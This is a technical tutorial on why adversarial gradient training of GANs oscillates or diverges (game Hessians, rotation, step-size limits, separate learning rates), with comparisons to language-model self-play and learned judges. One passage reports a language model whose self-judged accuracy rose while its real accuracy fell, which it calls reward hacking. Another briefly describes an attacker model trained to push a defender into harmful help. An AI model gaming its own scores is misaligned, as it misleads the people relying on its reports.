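# Stabilising adversarial gradient training: what GANs teach and what carries over to language-model self-play

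## Training two networks against each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of bedrooms. The discriminator receives both real and generated pictures and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups better, and the generator to produce samples that receive higher probabilities. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

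Four years later, GANs were one of the dominant ways of generating images, but they were also known for being hard to train. Some runs converge, while others oscillate or end with a generator that produces the same few images repeatedly. These problems arise because the two networks follow different losses, and each loss depends on both networks. Language models that train against a judge, an opponent or an attacker share this set-up.

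### The GAN objective

Write D(x) for the discriminator's probability that x is real, and G(z) for the sample that the generator makes from random input z. Goodfellow and colleagues gave both networks a single value function:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real data and the second over random inputs. The discriminator maximises V, which is the same as minimising the usual loss of a two-class classifier. The generator minimises V, but it affects only the second term.

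For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)) at each point x, where p_data is the density of real data and p_model the density of generated samples. An output of 0.8 therefore means that real data are four times as dense at that point as generated samples. The generator has no direct access to the real data and learns about them only through the gradient, which runs from the discriminator's output back through the generated sample to the generator's weights.

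With the best discriminator for a given generator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal, so the generator does best when its samples follow the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, and V equals −log 4, about −1.386.

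This argument treats D and G as arbitrary functions that training can change point by point. Real training changes network weights instead, which removes the convexity that the convergence proof needs. In his survey *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Ian Goodfellow acknowledged that theory did not predict whether GANs made of deep networks would converge. He also identified the approach's main disadvantage, which is that finding the equilibrium of a game is harder than minimising a function.

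The generator's loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), gives it little gradient early in training, when its samples are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them, so that D(G(z)) is close to zero. Let a be the discriminator's raw score before the final sigmoid σ, so that D(G(z)) = σ(a). The derivative of the loss with respect to a is then −σ(a), which has size 0.01 if D(G(z)) = 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. The derivative of this loss is −(1 − σ(a)), which has the same sign but size 0.99 in the same situation. This non-saturating loss became the usual choice in practice. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* acknowledges that its motive is heuristic, namely to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing.

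A game is zero-sum if the players' losses always add up to zero. The original GAN game is zero-sum because one player minimises what the other maximises, but switching to the non-saturating loss removes this property. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) notes that people usually train a variant that is not zero-sum, although the derivation leads to a zero-sum game. Theorems about zero-sum games therefore describe most actual GANs only approximately.

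### Equilibrium, simultaneous gradient and game Hessian

Player 1 controls the parameters w₁ and has loss ℓ₁(w₁, w₂), and player 2 controls w₂ and has loss ℓ₂(w₁, w₂). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of parameter settings at which neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can do so with a small change. The local version is the realistic target for neural networks. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, observe that a global equilibrium may not exist when the losses are not convex, and that finding one is harder than finding the global minimum of a network's loss, which gradient methods cannot guarantee.

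In the smallest useful example, each player controls one number. Player 1 chooses x to minimise L(x, y) = xy, and player 2 chooses y to maximise it, so ℓ₁ = xy and ℓ₂ = −xy. The only equilibrium is the origin. Whenever y is not zero, player 1 can gain by lowering x if y is positive or raising it if y is negative. Likewise, player 2 can gain by changing y whenever x is not zero. At the origin, neither player can change L by moving alone. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* calls it "something of a pathological equilibrium" for this reason, but the game is still useful because every step of training can be worked out by hand.

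Balduzzi and colleagues describe training with two objects. The simultaneous gradient ξ stacks each player's gradient of its own loss in its own parameters:

ξ(w) = (∇₁ℓ₁, ∇₂ℓ₂)

For L = xy this gives ξ = (y, −x). Training with step size h then follows the rule

w ← w − hξ(w)

in which both players move at once and each goes downhill on its own loss. The game Hessian H is the matrix of derivatives of ξ. Its diagonal blocks hold each player's curvature in its own parameters, and its off-diagonal blocks hold the change in one player's gradient when the other player moves. For L = xy, H has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

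Unlike the Hessian of a single loss, a game Hessian need not be symmetric. It splits uniquely into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero, both players are in effect descending one common function. The antisymmetric part produces rotation, which carries the players around an equilibrium rather than towards it. In the game xy, the symmetric part is zero.

H also decides whether training converges. Close to a fixed point w\*, where ξ = 0, one step multiplies the distance vector w − w\* by the matrix I − hH. Each eigenvalue λ of H turns into 1 − hλ, and the step shrinks the distance if all these numbers have absolute value below 1. That works out as

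h < 2 Re(λ) / |λ|²

for every λ. If all eigenvalues of H have positive real part, a small enough h will do. A large imaginary part, the mark of strong rotation, can force h to be tiny. For L = xy the eigenvalues are i and −i, the real part is zero, and no step size qualifies: the players circle the origin or spiral away from it.

Sign conventions differ between papers. Mescheder and colleagues have both players ascend a utility instead of descending a loss, so in their papers convergence requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) keeps the descent convention but calls H the Jacobian.

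A training run that has converged may not have reached an equilibrium, and some equilibria repel gradient training. *MultiLRSGA* (2026), a recent method for games with many players, states that at a local Nash equilibrium in the interior of the parameter space, ξ must vanish and no player's own curvature can be negative in any direction. The curvature condition involves only the diagonal blocks of H, whereas convergence depends on all of H. Letcher and colleagues give small games that show the difference. Suppose both players minimise xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by moving alone, but H has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and gradient steps starting from (0.1, −0.1) move ever further from the origin. Now suppose the losses are ℓ₁ = x³ + xy and ℓ₂ = −xy. The origin passes their test for a stable fixed point, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium because player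 1 can lower its loss by moving x slightly below zero.

### Why a falling loss no longer signals progress

When a network minimises a single loss L, a gradient step of small size h changes L by about −h‖∇L‖². The loss falls until the gradient reaches zero, so the loss curve is a fair measure of training progress.

In a zero-sum game player 1's loss changes in one step by about

h(‖∇₂ℓ₁‖² − ‖∇₁ℓ₁‖²)

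The negative term comes from player 1's own step and the positive term from the opponent's. Player 1's loss falls whenever its own gradient is larger than the opponent's, so a falling loss doesn't indicate how close the players are to equilibrium.

The game xy shows this in a single step. Start at x = 1, y = 2 with h = 0.1. The new position is x = 0.8, y = 2.1, and L has dropped from 2 to 1.68. This 16 per cent fall would look like progress, but the distance from the equilibrium at the origin has grown from 2.236 to 2.247. The level of the loss doesn't help either, because L is zero at the equilibrium but also everywhere else on the two axes, such as at (5, 0). GANs have the same ambiguity. A discriminator that outputs ½ for every input gives V = −log 4 whatever the generator produces, so V can be the same when the discriminator has learned nothing as when the generator is perfect.

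Mescheder and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, once with ordinary alternating updates and once with their own correction. The losses swung widely in the ordinary run and stayed almost flat in the corrected one. Yet the inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the pictures are, improved at a comparable rate in both, and the corrected run finished only slightly ahead. The runs also differed in their use of batch normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction. It is still good evidence that a large difference in loss curves can occur without a similar difference in sample quality. Letcher and colleagues say more generally that GAN losses are not useful guides to image quality, and that substitutes such as the inception score are tied to one domain and do not replace looking at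 the samples.

With language models the gap can be wider, because the score itself may be wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small language model answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and learned from its own verdicts on its answers, which it gave without seeing a reference solution. Self-play, in which a model trains with or against itself, its copies or its earlier versions, raised the share of answers that the model judged correct from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202. This is reward hacking, in which a model's score rises without improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Rotation is not needed to explain this result, and a method that only stopped rotation would not prevent it.

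### Language models as the players

Three kinds of game between language models resemble the GAN game closely enough to compare.

A text generator can train together with a discriminator that scores text, usually called a learned judge. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's written answers. As the student trained, the judge kept learning to score the teacher's answers above the student's.

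Opponents have equal roles in board games, in debates before a judge, and in preference games, where two policies answer the same prompt and the one whose answer is preferred wins. Such opponents usually train by self-play, which *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) traces from the Go and chess programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero to language models.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model against a defender model. The attacker rewords requests to make the defender help with harmful ones or refuse harmless ones. They avoided a zero-sum game because an attacker with exactly opposed rewards could win by making the defender produce gibberish.

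In all three the players write text, and a string of discrete words blocks the path by which a GAN's generator receives the discriminator's gradient. The standard way round is the policy gradient. A language model with parameters θ, in this setting a policy, gives each answer y a probability π(y), and the answer earns a reward R(y). The gradient of the average reward is then

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)]

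A policy can be trained by sampling some answers, scoring them, and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. This doesn't require differentiating R, so the judge can be any procedure that returns a number. The training signal is noisier than a GAN generator's, however, because it includes only how well each sample did, not the direction in which to alter it. Subtracting a baseline, a typical reward for that prompt, from each score reduces the noise.

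Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four answers and rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the good answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. GRPO therefore doesn't need a critic, a second network that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says is typically as large as the policy. Chi and colleagues used groups of eight. Because only relative scores count, the student's advantages don't change if the judge raises all eight scores by the same amount.

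Most such training adds a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its output distribution away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The policy maximises

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own answers and β sets the price. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the reason: the penalty steadies learning when the reward model is noisy or wrong. Paulus and colleagues put one on both attacker and defender, partly to keep their outputs within readable text. Opinion on its value varies. Chi and colleagues set β to only 0.001, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent models whose developers left the penalty out.

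Many GAN remedies use H or the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. A policy gradient computes neither, so the question is which remedies also work for these games.

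## Diagnosing a run that circles

Adversarial training can fail to settle for several reasons, and the remedies differ. The players may circle an equilibrium because nothing pulls them toward it. They may overshoot it because the step size is too large for the strength of the pull. One player may also diverge on its own. The game L = xy is a pure example of circling.

### Circling in the game xy

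Start at x = 1, y = 0, at distance 1 from the equilibrium, with step size h = 0.1. If both players move at once, each step is

x ← x − 0.1y,  y ← y + 0.1x

The first three steps give (1, 0.1), (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). Player 2 raises y as long as x is positive, and the larger y becomes, the faster player 1 lowers x. After about 16 steps x reaches zero, where player 1 should stop. But y is then at its largest, so x keeps falling below zero. A full turn around the origin takes about 63 steps.

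Each turn is also wider than the last. The step (−hy, hx) is at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y), and its length is h times the distance from the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a per cent, per step. It reaches 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not reverse it. With h = 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to turn as far as they did in 100, and by then their distance from the origin is 1.05.

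If the players take turns, player 2 responds to the x that player 1 has just chosen. The quantity x² − hxy + y² then stays exactly constant, and the players follow a slightly flattened circle. From the same start, their distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026 however long training lasts. The failure is easier to miss because the distance never grows beyond this range.

The loss oscillates in both cases. L is positive when x and y have the same sign and negative otherwise, so it rises and falls twice in every turn. With simultaneous steps, the swings also grow, from a height of 0.5 at the start to about 1.35 after 100 steps.

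### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN that behaves in the same way. In their Dirac-GAN, all real data lie at the point 0 on a line. The generator puts all its samples at a single point θ, and the discriminator gives each point x the raw score ψx, where a high score marks a point as generated. Each network therefore has one parameter. With the original GAN loss, the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises

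L(θ, ψ) = −log(1 + e^(−θψ)) − log 2

The simultaneous gradient is (gψ, −gθ), where g = 1/(1 + e^(θψ)) is always positive and equals ½ at the origin. This is the game xy with a variable speed. The eigenvalues of H at the equilibrium are ±i/2, and with infinitely small steps θ² + ψ² never changes. Simultaneous steps of any fixed size increase θ² + ψ² unless the run starts at the equilibrium. With alternating steps, the simulations ran in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging.

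Suppose the generator's point starts to the right of the data. The discriminator learns a positive slope, which pushes the generator left towards the data. While the generator is still on the right, a steeper slope improves the discriminator's objective, so the slope keeps growing. It is steepest when the generator reaches the data, and it pushes the generator past it. The discriminator then has to flatten and reverse its slope, and the same thing happens from the left.

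Nothing in this game holds the discriminator at zero slope. When the generator is off target, a steeper slope always lowers the discriminator's loss slightly, so there is no best slope. When the generator is exactly on target, every slope gives the same loss, so the discriminator gets no gradient to flatten it, and any remaining slope pushes the generator away.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that image GANs have the same weakness. Natural images probably fill only a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can score every real image zero and still slope steeply in directions leading away from them. The loss on real images does not penalise those slopes, but the generator's updates depend on them.

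### Separating rotation from attraction

The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the game Hessian H = S + A are

S = ½(H + Hᵀ),  A = ½(H − Hᵀ)

If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and both players descend one common function. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call it a Hamiltonian game, after the function that gives a mechanical system's total energy. Training conserves ½‖ξ‖² in a Hamiltonian game, just as a frictionless system conserves its energy.

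The proof is short. The gradient of ½‖ξ‖² is Hᵀξ, so as the players move along −ξ the quantity changes at the rate −ξᵀHξ. The number ξᵀAξ equals its own negative, because A is antisymmetric, and must be zero. What remains is

rate of change of ½‖ξ‖² = −ξᵀSξ

which is zero if S is zero. In the game xy, ½‖ξ‖² is ½(x² + y²), and its level sets are the circles that the players follow.

The formula can help diagnose a run in any game, because it holds whether or not S is zero. With small steps, only S can change the size of the gradient, so if the parameters keep moving while the gradient norm stays level, rotation is a likely cause. The norm needs to be measured on a large batch, because noise from small batches keeps it away from zero even in ordinary minimisation. Balduzzi and colleagues use the sign of ξᵀSξ as a test. Near a fixed point, it is positive if S has only positive eigenvalues, negative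 if S has only negative ones, and can take either sign if S has both. Gradient descent on ½‖ξ‖² would lead straight to the equilibrium of xy. Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment, two corrections that use second derivatives, both build on this observation.

Zero-sum games don't always produce rotation, though they do when the players' losses are products such as xy. Suppose player 1 chooses x to minimise x² + y², and player 2 chooses y to minimise −(x² + y²). This game is zero-sum, but its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 2 and −2, so nothing rotates. Player 1 moves x to zero, while player 2 moves y away from zero without limit. A correction for rotation would do nothing here, because A, the antisymmetric part of the Hessian, is zero.

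Conversely, the losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y do not add up to zero, but S is zero and the players circle the point (a, b). Letcher and colleagues also note that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player whose loss is minus the sum of the others. Knowing that a game with many players is zero-sum therefore helps very little in predicting how training will behave.

### How small the step must be

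Most games have both attraction and rotation, and the step size decides which one wins. Write an eigenvalue of H as λ = a + ib, with a the attraction and b the rotation. The factor 1 − hλ, by which one step multiplies the matching part of the distance, then has the squared size

(1 − ha)² + h²b² = 1 − 2ha + h²(a² + b²)

This is below 1 exactly when h < 2a / (a² + b²), which is the step-size limit given earlier. The attraction lowers the distance in proportion to h, while the overshoot from moving in straight lines raises it in proportion to h². *The Numerics of GANs* points out how quickly the limit tightens. If the rotation is q times as strong as the attraction, the largest safe step shrinks roughly as 1/q².

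Balduzzi and colleagues tested a game with weak attraction and strong rotation:

ℓ₁ = ½x² + 10xy,  ℓ₂ = ½y² − 10xy

Its eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i, so the limit is 2/101, or about 0.0198. In their runs, gradient descent converged extremely slowly at a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. The formula gives the same pattern. At 0.01 the distance shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step and takes about 139 steps to halve. It grows by 2 per cent per step at 0.032 and by 35 per cent at 0.1.

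The slow run's step size of 0.01 is almost exactly the best one for this game, a/|λ|² = 1/101, so plain simultaneous steps cannot do noticeably better. Without the 10xy terms, a step size of 1 would reach the equilibrium in a single step.

Cutting the step size by a factor of ten is an easy way to test why a run's oscillations are growing. If the oscillations begin to shrink, there was some attraction to the equilibrium and the step was too large. If they only grow more slowly, the attraction is absent or too weak even for the smaller step, and the update rule or the loss has to change.

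### When a GAN is locally stable

One year before the Dirac-GAN, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that, under their assumptions, a GAN that starts close enough to its equilibrium approaches it at an exponential rate if the steps are small. This is compatible with the Dirac-GAN result, although the two look like opposites, and the difference between them shows where a GAN's stability comes from.

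They assume that the equilibrium generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and that the equilibrium discriminator gives every real sample a raw score of zero, which is a probability of ½. The loss must be curved at zero, as the original GAN loss is. A small change in the networks' parameters must either have a second-order effect on certain measures of error or leave the network equivalent to the equilibrium one. Finally, every generator near the equilibrium must have the same support as the real data, meaning that it puts samples in the same region.

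With the discriminator's parameters first, H at the equilibrium has the form

H = [ Q  −P ; Pᵀ  0 ]

The generator's own block is zero because a discriminator that scores zero everywhere gives all nearby generators the same loss. The blocks −P and Pᵀ produce the rotation, so all the attraction comes from Q, the discriminator's own curvature. The rotation extends this attraction to the generator by turning generator errors into discriminator errors, which Q then reduces. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this is enough to give all eigenvalues the right sign if Q is positive definite and P maps no direction of the generator's parameters to zero. Directions that only lead to equivalent equilibria are harmless.

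Q is proportional to the squared sensitivity of the score to the discriminator's parameters, averaged over the real data. In the Dirac-GAN the score is ψx, so its sensitivity to ψ is x, which is zero for all real data. Q is therefore zero and only the rotation is left. The assumption on supports fails, as Mescheder and colleagues note, because a generator at θ = 0.01 puts no samples where the real data are.

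Nagarajan and Kolter also give an example that converges. The real data are uniform between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies uniform noise by a number a, and the discriminator's score is wx². Q is 0.1 and P has size ⅓, so the eigenvalues are about 0.05 ± 0.33i and simultaneous steps converge locally for h below 0.9. A Wasserstein GAN is a variant whose loss is linear in the score and so has no curvature. Using one in this example makes Q zero, and the players orbit forever.

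Strictly, the supports differ in this example too, because a generator with a = 1.01 puts some samples slightly outside the range of the data. The example still satisfies a weaker version of the assumption, which requires the equilibrium discriminator, and any equivalent discriminator close to it, to also score zero wherever slightly altered generators would put samples. Only w = 0 scores zero on the uniform data, and it scores zero everywhere else too. The Dirac-GAN fails this condition because every slope scores zero at the data point, but nonzero slopes don't score zero next to it.

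Real data are rarely a single point, so in practice stability depends on how spread out they are. Mescheder and colleagues calculated the effect of spread for the Dirac-GAN by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both the real and the generated point. For small σ, the eigenvalues have real part σ²/4 and absolute value ½, so the step size must be below 2σ². With σ = 1 the limit is loose, but with σ = 0.01 it is 0.0002. Training can therefore be stable in theory and still circle at any practical step size.

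The generator's non-saturating loss changes this little. Nagarajan and Kolter show that it leaves H at the equilibrium unchanged. Mescheder and colleagues found that the Dirac-GAN does converge with this loss when steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, overshoot again outweighs that convergence close to the equilibrium, because the eigenvalues there are still imaginary.

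### Rotation in trained GANs

Toy games show that circling can happen, but we need measurements to know whether it happens in real networks. The measurements so far come from small or medium-sized GANs.

In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder and colleagues trained a GAN on eight narrow Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, each with standard deviation 0.01. Both networks had four hidden layers of 16 units. With simultaneous updates, the generator's samples jumped from cluster to cluster and had not settled after 20,000 steps. Training with their own correction did converge, so they used the point it reached to compute the eigenvalues of H for the uncorrected game. Most lay very close to the imaginary axis, as the calculation for narrow data suggests.

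Balduzzi and colleagues saw a related pattern when they trained on a grid of 16 clusters. Under simultaneous training, the generator first showed mode collapse, producing only a few of the kinds of output it should, and later hopped between modes. They compare the hopping to the cycles in xy. The comparison is plausible because their correction for rotation removed the problem, but they did not measure the cycle.

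Berard, Gidel and colleagues tested for rotation on images in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). Computing all the eigenvalues takes too much computation for large networks, so they used a method that needs only gradients. They drew a straight line from the parameters at the start of training to those at the best point of the run, and extended it slightly past that point. At points along the line they recorded the path-angle, the cosine of the angle between ξ and the line.

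If the end point only attracts, ξ lies along the line, and the cosine switches sign abruptly as the line passes the end point. If the players rotate around it, ξ is at right angles to the line almost everywhere, so the cosine is near zero. But training never stops exactly at the fixed point, so the line misses it slightly. Close to the fixed point, the line therefore runs along one of the small circles, which produces a bump in the cosine.

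The game xy is a simple example of the bump. Along the line y = 0.01, which misses the equilibrium by 0.01, the gradient at x = s is (0.01, −s). The cosine of the angle between this gradient and the line is 0.01 at s = 1, about 0.1 at s = 0.1, and 1 at s = 0. When a game has both attraction and rotation, the cosine curve has both a sign switch and a bump, and the bump is higher when rotation dominates.

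Berard and colleagues applied the test to a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. On each dataset they trained a GAN with the non-saturating loss and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, a loss term that penalises the size of the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input. They found a bump in every case, and the largest eigenvalues of H had large imaginary parts, which confirmed the finding. The non-saturating GAN's eigenvalues clustered nearer the imaginary axis, while the Wasserstein GAN's spread further to the right, where attraction is stronger.

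They suggest that this difference might explain why the Wasserstein version did slightly better. But the two versions differ in more than their eigenvalues, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of rotation. The end points were the best parameters of each run, so successful GANs evidently rotate too, and a bump in the path-angle does not prove that a run has failed.

*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) reports the full spectrum of a smaller GAN, with 723 parameters, trained on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. Many eigenvalues were close to real and only some were close to imaginary, and many eigenvectors lay mostly in one player's parameters. So in much of its parameter space, this GAN behaved like ordinary minimisation. An update rule that suits pure rotation may work poorly in those directions.

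Berard and colleagues also asked whether the resting points were local Nash equilibria. One clearly negative eigenvalue in a player's own block of H rules this out, and they found negative eigenvalues for the generator in every GAN they trained. The generator had stopped at a saddle point of its loss and could have improved with the discriminator held fixed. In the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was also at a saddle point of its loss. The inception scores were still good, and most of these points were stable under training. At least one was unstable, because some eigenvalues of H had negative real parts, but performance was similar.

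A small game of theirs shows how a saddle can hold the players in place. The generator has parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the discriminator has φ, and the losses are

ℓ_G = (θ₂ − φθ₁ − 1)² − ½(θ₁ + φθ₂ − 1)²,  ℓ_D = φ(5θ₁ + 4θ₂ − 9)

At θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 and φ = 0, the generator's curvatures are 2 and −1, so it can lower its loss by changing θ₁. When θ₁ changes, φ changes too and rotates the saddle, so the direction that lowered the loss now raises it. The eigenvalues of the full H are about 0.18 and 0.41 ± 3.27i, all with positive real part, so training with small steps returns to the point. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle rotates fast enough.

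Rotation can stabilise a point as well as destabilise it, so removing rotation doesn't necessarily improve a run. A GAN that produces good samples may also fail a test for a local Nash equilibrium. Whether a suitable equilibrium exists is a separate problem.

### Symptoms and likely causes

The checks in this table narrow down the cause of a symptom. These checks must be combined with inspecting the samples, because GANs can rotate and still do well.

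| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Losses oscillate at a steady size, and the gradient norm stays level | Rotation with little attraction, typically with alternating updates | Cut the step size: the cycle takes more steps but keeps its size |
| Oscillations and parameter norms both grow | A step size above the limit, or no attraction at all | Cut the step size tenfold: shrinking oscillations point to the step size, slower growth to missing or very weak attraction |
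| One player's parameters grow without oscillating | That player's own loss curves downwards, or the discriminator keeps gaining from a steeper slope because real and generated samples do not overlap | Freeze the other player and see whether the growth continues |
| Samples hop between modes | The players circle an equilibrium, especially if the modes are narrow | Compare saved checkpoints: a return to earlier modes suggests a cycle, while staying on a few modes suggests mode collapse |
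| Training converges very slowly, and a slightly larger step makes it diverge | Rotation much stronger than attraction | Compute the path-angle, or the largest eigenvalues of H if the network is small |
| Losses oscillate while samples improve | Rotation around a good point | Continue, and judge the run by its samples |

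## Choosing the order, speed and look-ahead of the updates

The remedies that add the least compute and memory to a run that circles leave both losses unchanged and change only how training turns gradients into steps. They use only first derivatives. Some, such as reordering the updates, add no overhead, while others need extra memory or a second gradient per step.

### Alternating steps and extra discriminator steps

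The easiest change is to let the players take turns. In the game xy, this replaces the outward spiral with a closed orbit. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to bilinear games xᵀAy, where x and y are vectors. Turn-taking is already common in GAN training. It can be slower, as *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* points out, because the second player has to wait for the first instead of computing its gradient in parallel.

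Many GANs also give the discriminator several steps for each generator step. Five is common for Wasserstein GANs. In the game xy, player 2's gradient is x, which does not change while player 1 waits, so five steps of size h add up to one step of size 5h. The orbit stays closed but becomes an ellipse on which y swings √5 (about 2.2) times as far as x. Similarly, Mescheder and colleagues proved that for the Dirac-GAN, the two-parameter GAN that circles, the eigenvalues of the combined update have absolute value 1 or more, however many steps each player takes per turn. Extra steps therefore cannot make its distance from the equilibrium shrink at a steady rate.

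In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) saw the same limit in simulations. Their generator had to learn the mean of a Gaussian distribution from a linear discriminator. This is the game xy in several dimensions, with a shifted equilibrium. They tried a gradient penalty, momentum and extra discriminator steps. The extra steps narrowed the cycles most but did not remove them.

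Extra discriminator steps should help because a fully trained discriminator would leave the generator with an ordinary minimisation problem. Training the discriminator fully after every generator step takes too much compute, but a discriminator that learns faster than the generator can approximate this.

### Separate learning rates

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the discriminator a learning rate b and the generator a learning rate a. If a is much smaller than b, the generator changes so slowly that the discriminator stays close to its best response. The theorem they use, which Borkar proved in 1997, states that both networks then converge with probability one, under five assumptions:

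- The gradients change at a limited rate as the parameters move. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, do not satisfy this.
- Both learning rates fall towards zero, and a/b falls towards zero too. The sum of each rate over all steps is infinite, but the sum of its squares is finite. At step n, b = n^(−0.6) and a = n^(−0.9) would qualify.
- The noise from small batches averages to zero and has limited variance.
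- For each fixed generator, the discriminator settles at a local optimum, and this optimum changes at a limited rate as the generator changes. The generator also settles if the discriminator always stays at that optimum.
- The parameters of both networks stay bounded.

The fourth assumption does most of the work. It makes training resemble a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds as well as it can. The generator is the leader and the discriminator the follower. If r(θ) is the discriminator's best response to generator parameters θ, the leader's loss is ℓ_G(θ, r(θ)), and its full gradient is

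∇_θ ℓ_G + (∂r/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_φ ℓ_G

where φ stands for the discriminator's parameters. Ordinary training computes only the first term. The second accounts for how the discriminator will respond, and it is usually too expensive to compute. In a zero-sum game it vanishes, because at its best response the discriminator has no gradient left. With the non-saturating loss it generally does not vanish, so the generator only approximately descends the leader's loss.

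A small game shows what a fast follower can do. Let player 1 minimise and player 2 maximise

L(x, y) = −½x² + 2xy − ½y²

With equal learning rates, the game Hessian has eigenvalues ±1.73i, and simultaneous steps spiral outwards. Player 2's best response is y = 2x, which turns L into 1.5x², so player 1 does best at x = 0 if player 2 always plays this response. With rates of 0.01 for x and 0.1 for y, simultaneous steps bring the players to the origin, and their distance from it shrinks by about 4.4 per cent per step in the long run. Swapping the rates makes the players diverge.

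Yet the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. With y held at 0, L is −½x², so player 1 gains by moving in either direction. This game meets all of Heusel and colleagues' assumptions, so it contradicts their claim that their rule converges to a local Nash equilibrium. Their theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the generator cannot gain by a small change once the discriminator has responded. This fits Berard and colleagues' finding that trained GANs often settle at points where the generator could still improve against a frozen discriminator.

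### What the two-rate experiments found

To compare runs, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which has since become a standard measure of image quality. It passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a trained image classifier, and records the activations of a late layer. If the activations have mean m and covariance C for generated images, and m_r and C_r for real ones, then

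FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single activation this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better. Unlike the inception score, FID compares generated images with real ones. It rose steadily when Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces, whereas the inception score sometimes stayed flat or changed in the wrong direction. But FID uses only means and covariances, so it can miss other differences.

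They tested separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator on DCGAN, an early convolutional image GAN, and on WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. They ran each setting eight times and tuned the learning rates for both methods. The table gives the best FID.

| Model and images | Discriminator rate, generator rate | FID with two rates | FID with one rate |
|---|---|---|---|
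| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.00001, 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001, 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN bedrooms | 0.00001, 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN bedrooms | 0.0003, 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The gains are large on three of the five tasks. With DCGAN, all the single-rate runs on CelebA and LSUN eventually diverged. In the WGAN-GP comparison, the two-rate method used one discriminator step per generator step, while the baseline used five, so the time saved may account for part of the gain.

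The DCGAN results do not test the theorem, however. In all three, the generator had the higher rate, by a factor of 50 on CelebA. Heusel and colleagues reply that how much one network disturbs the other depends on the size of the gradients, the architecture and the loss as well as the learning rate. This is true, but it means the experiments mainly support tuning the two rates separately and give little evidence about which should be higher. Using two rates made no difference on BEGAN, another GAN design.

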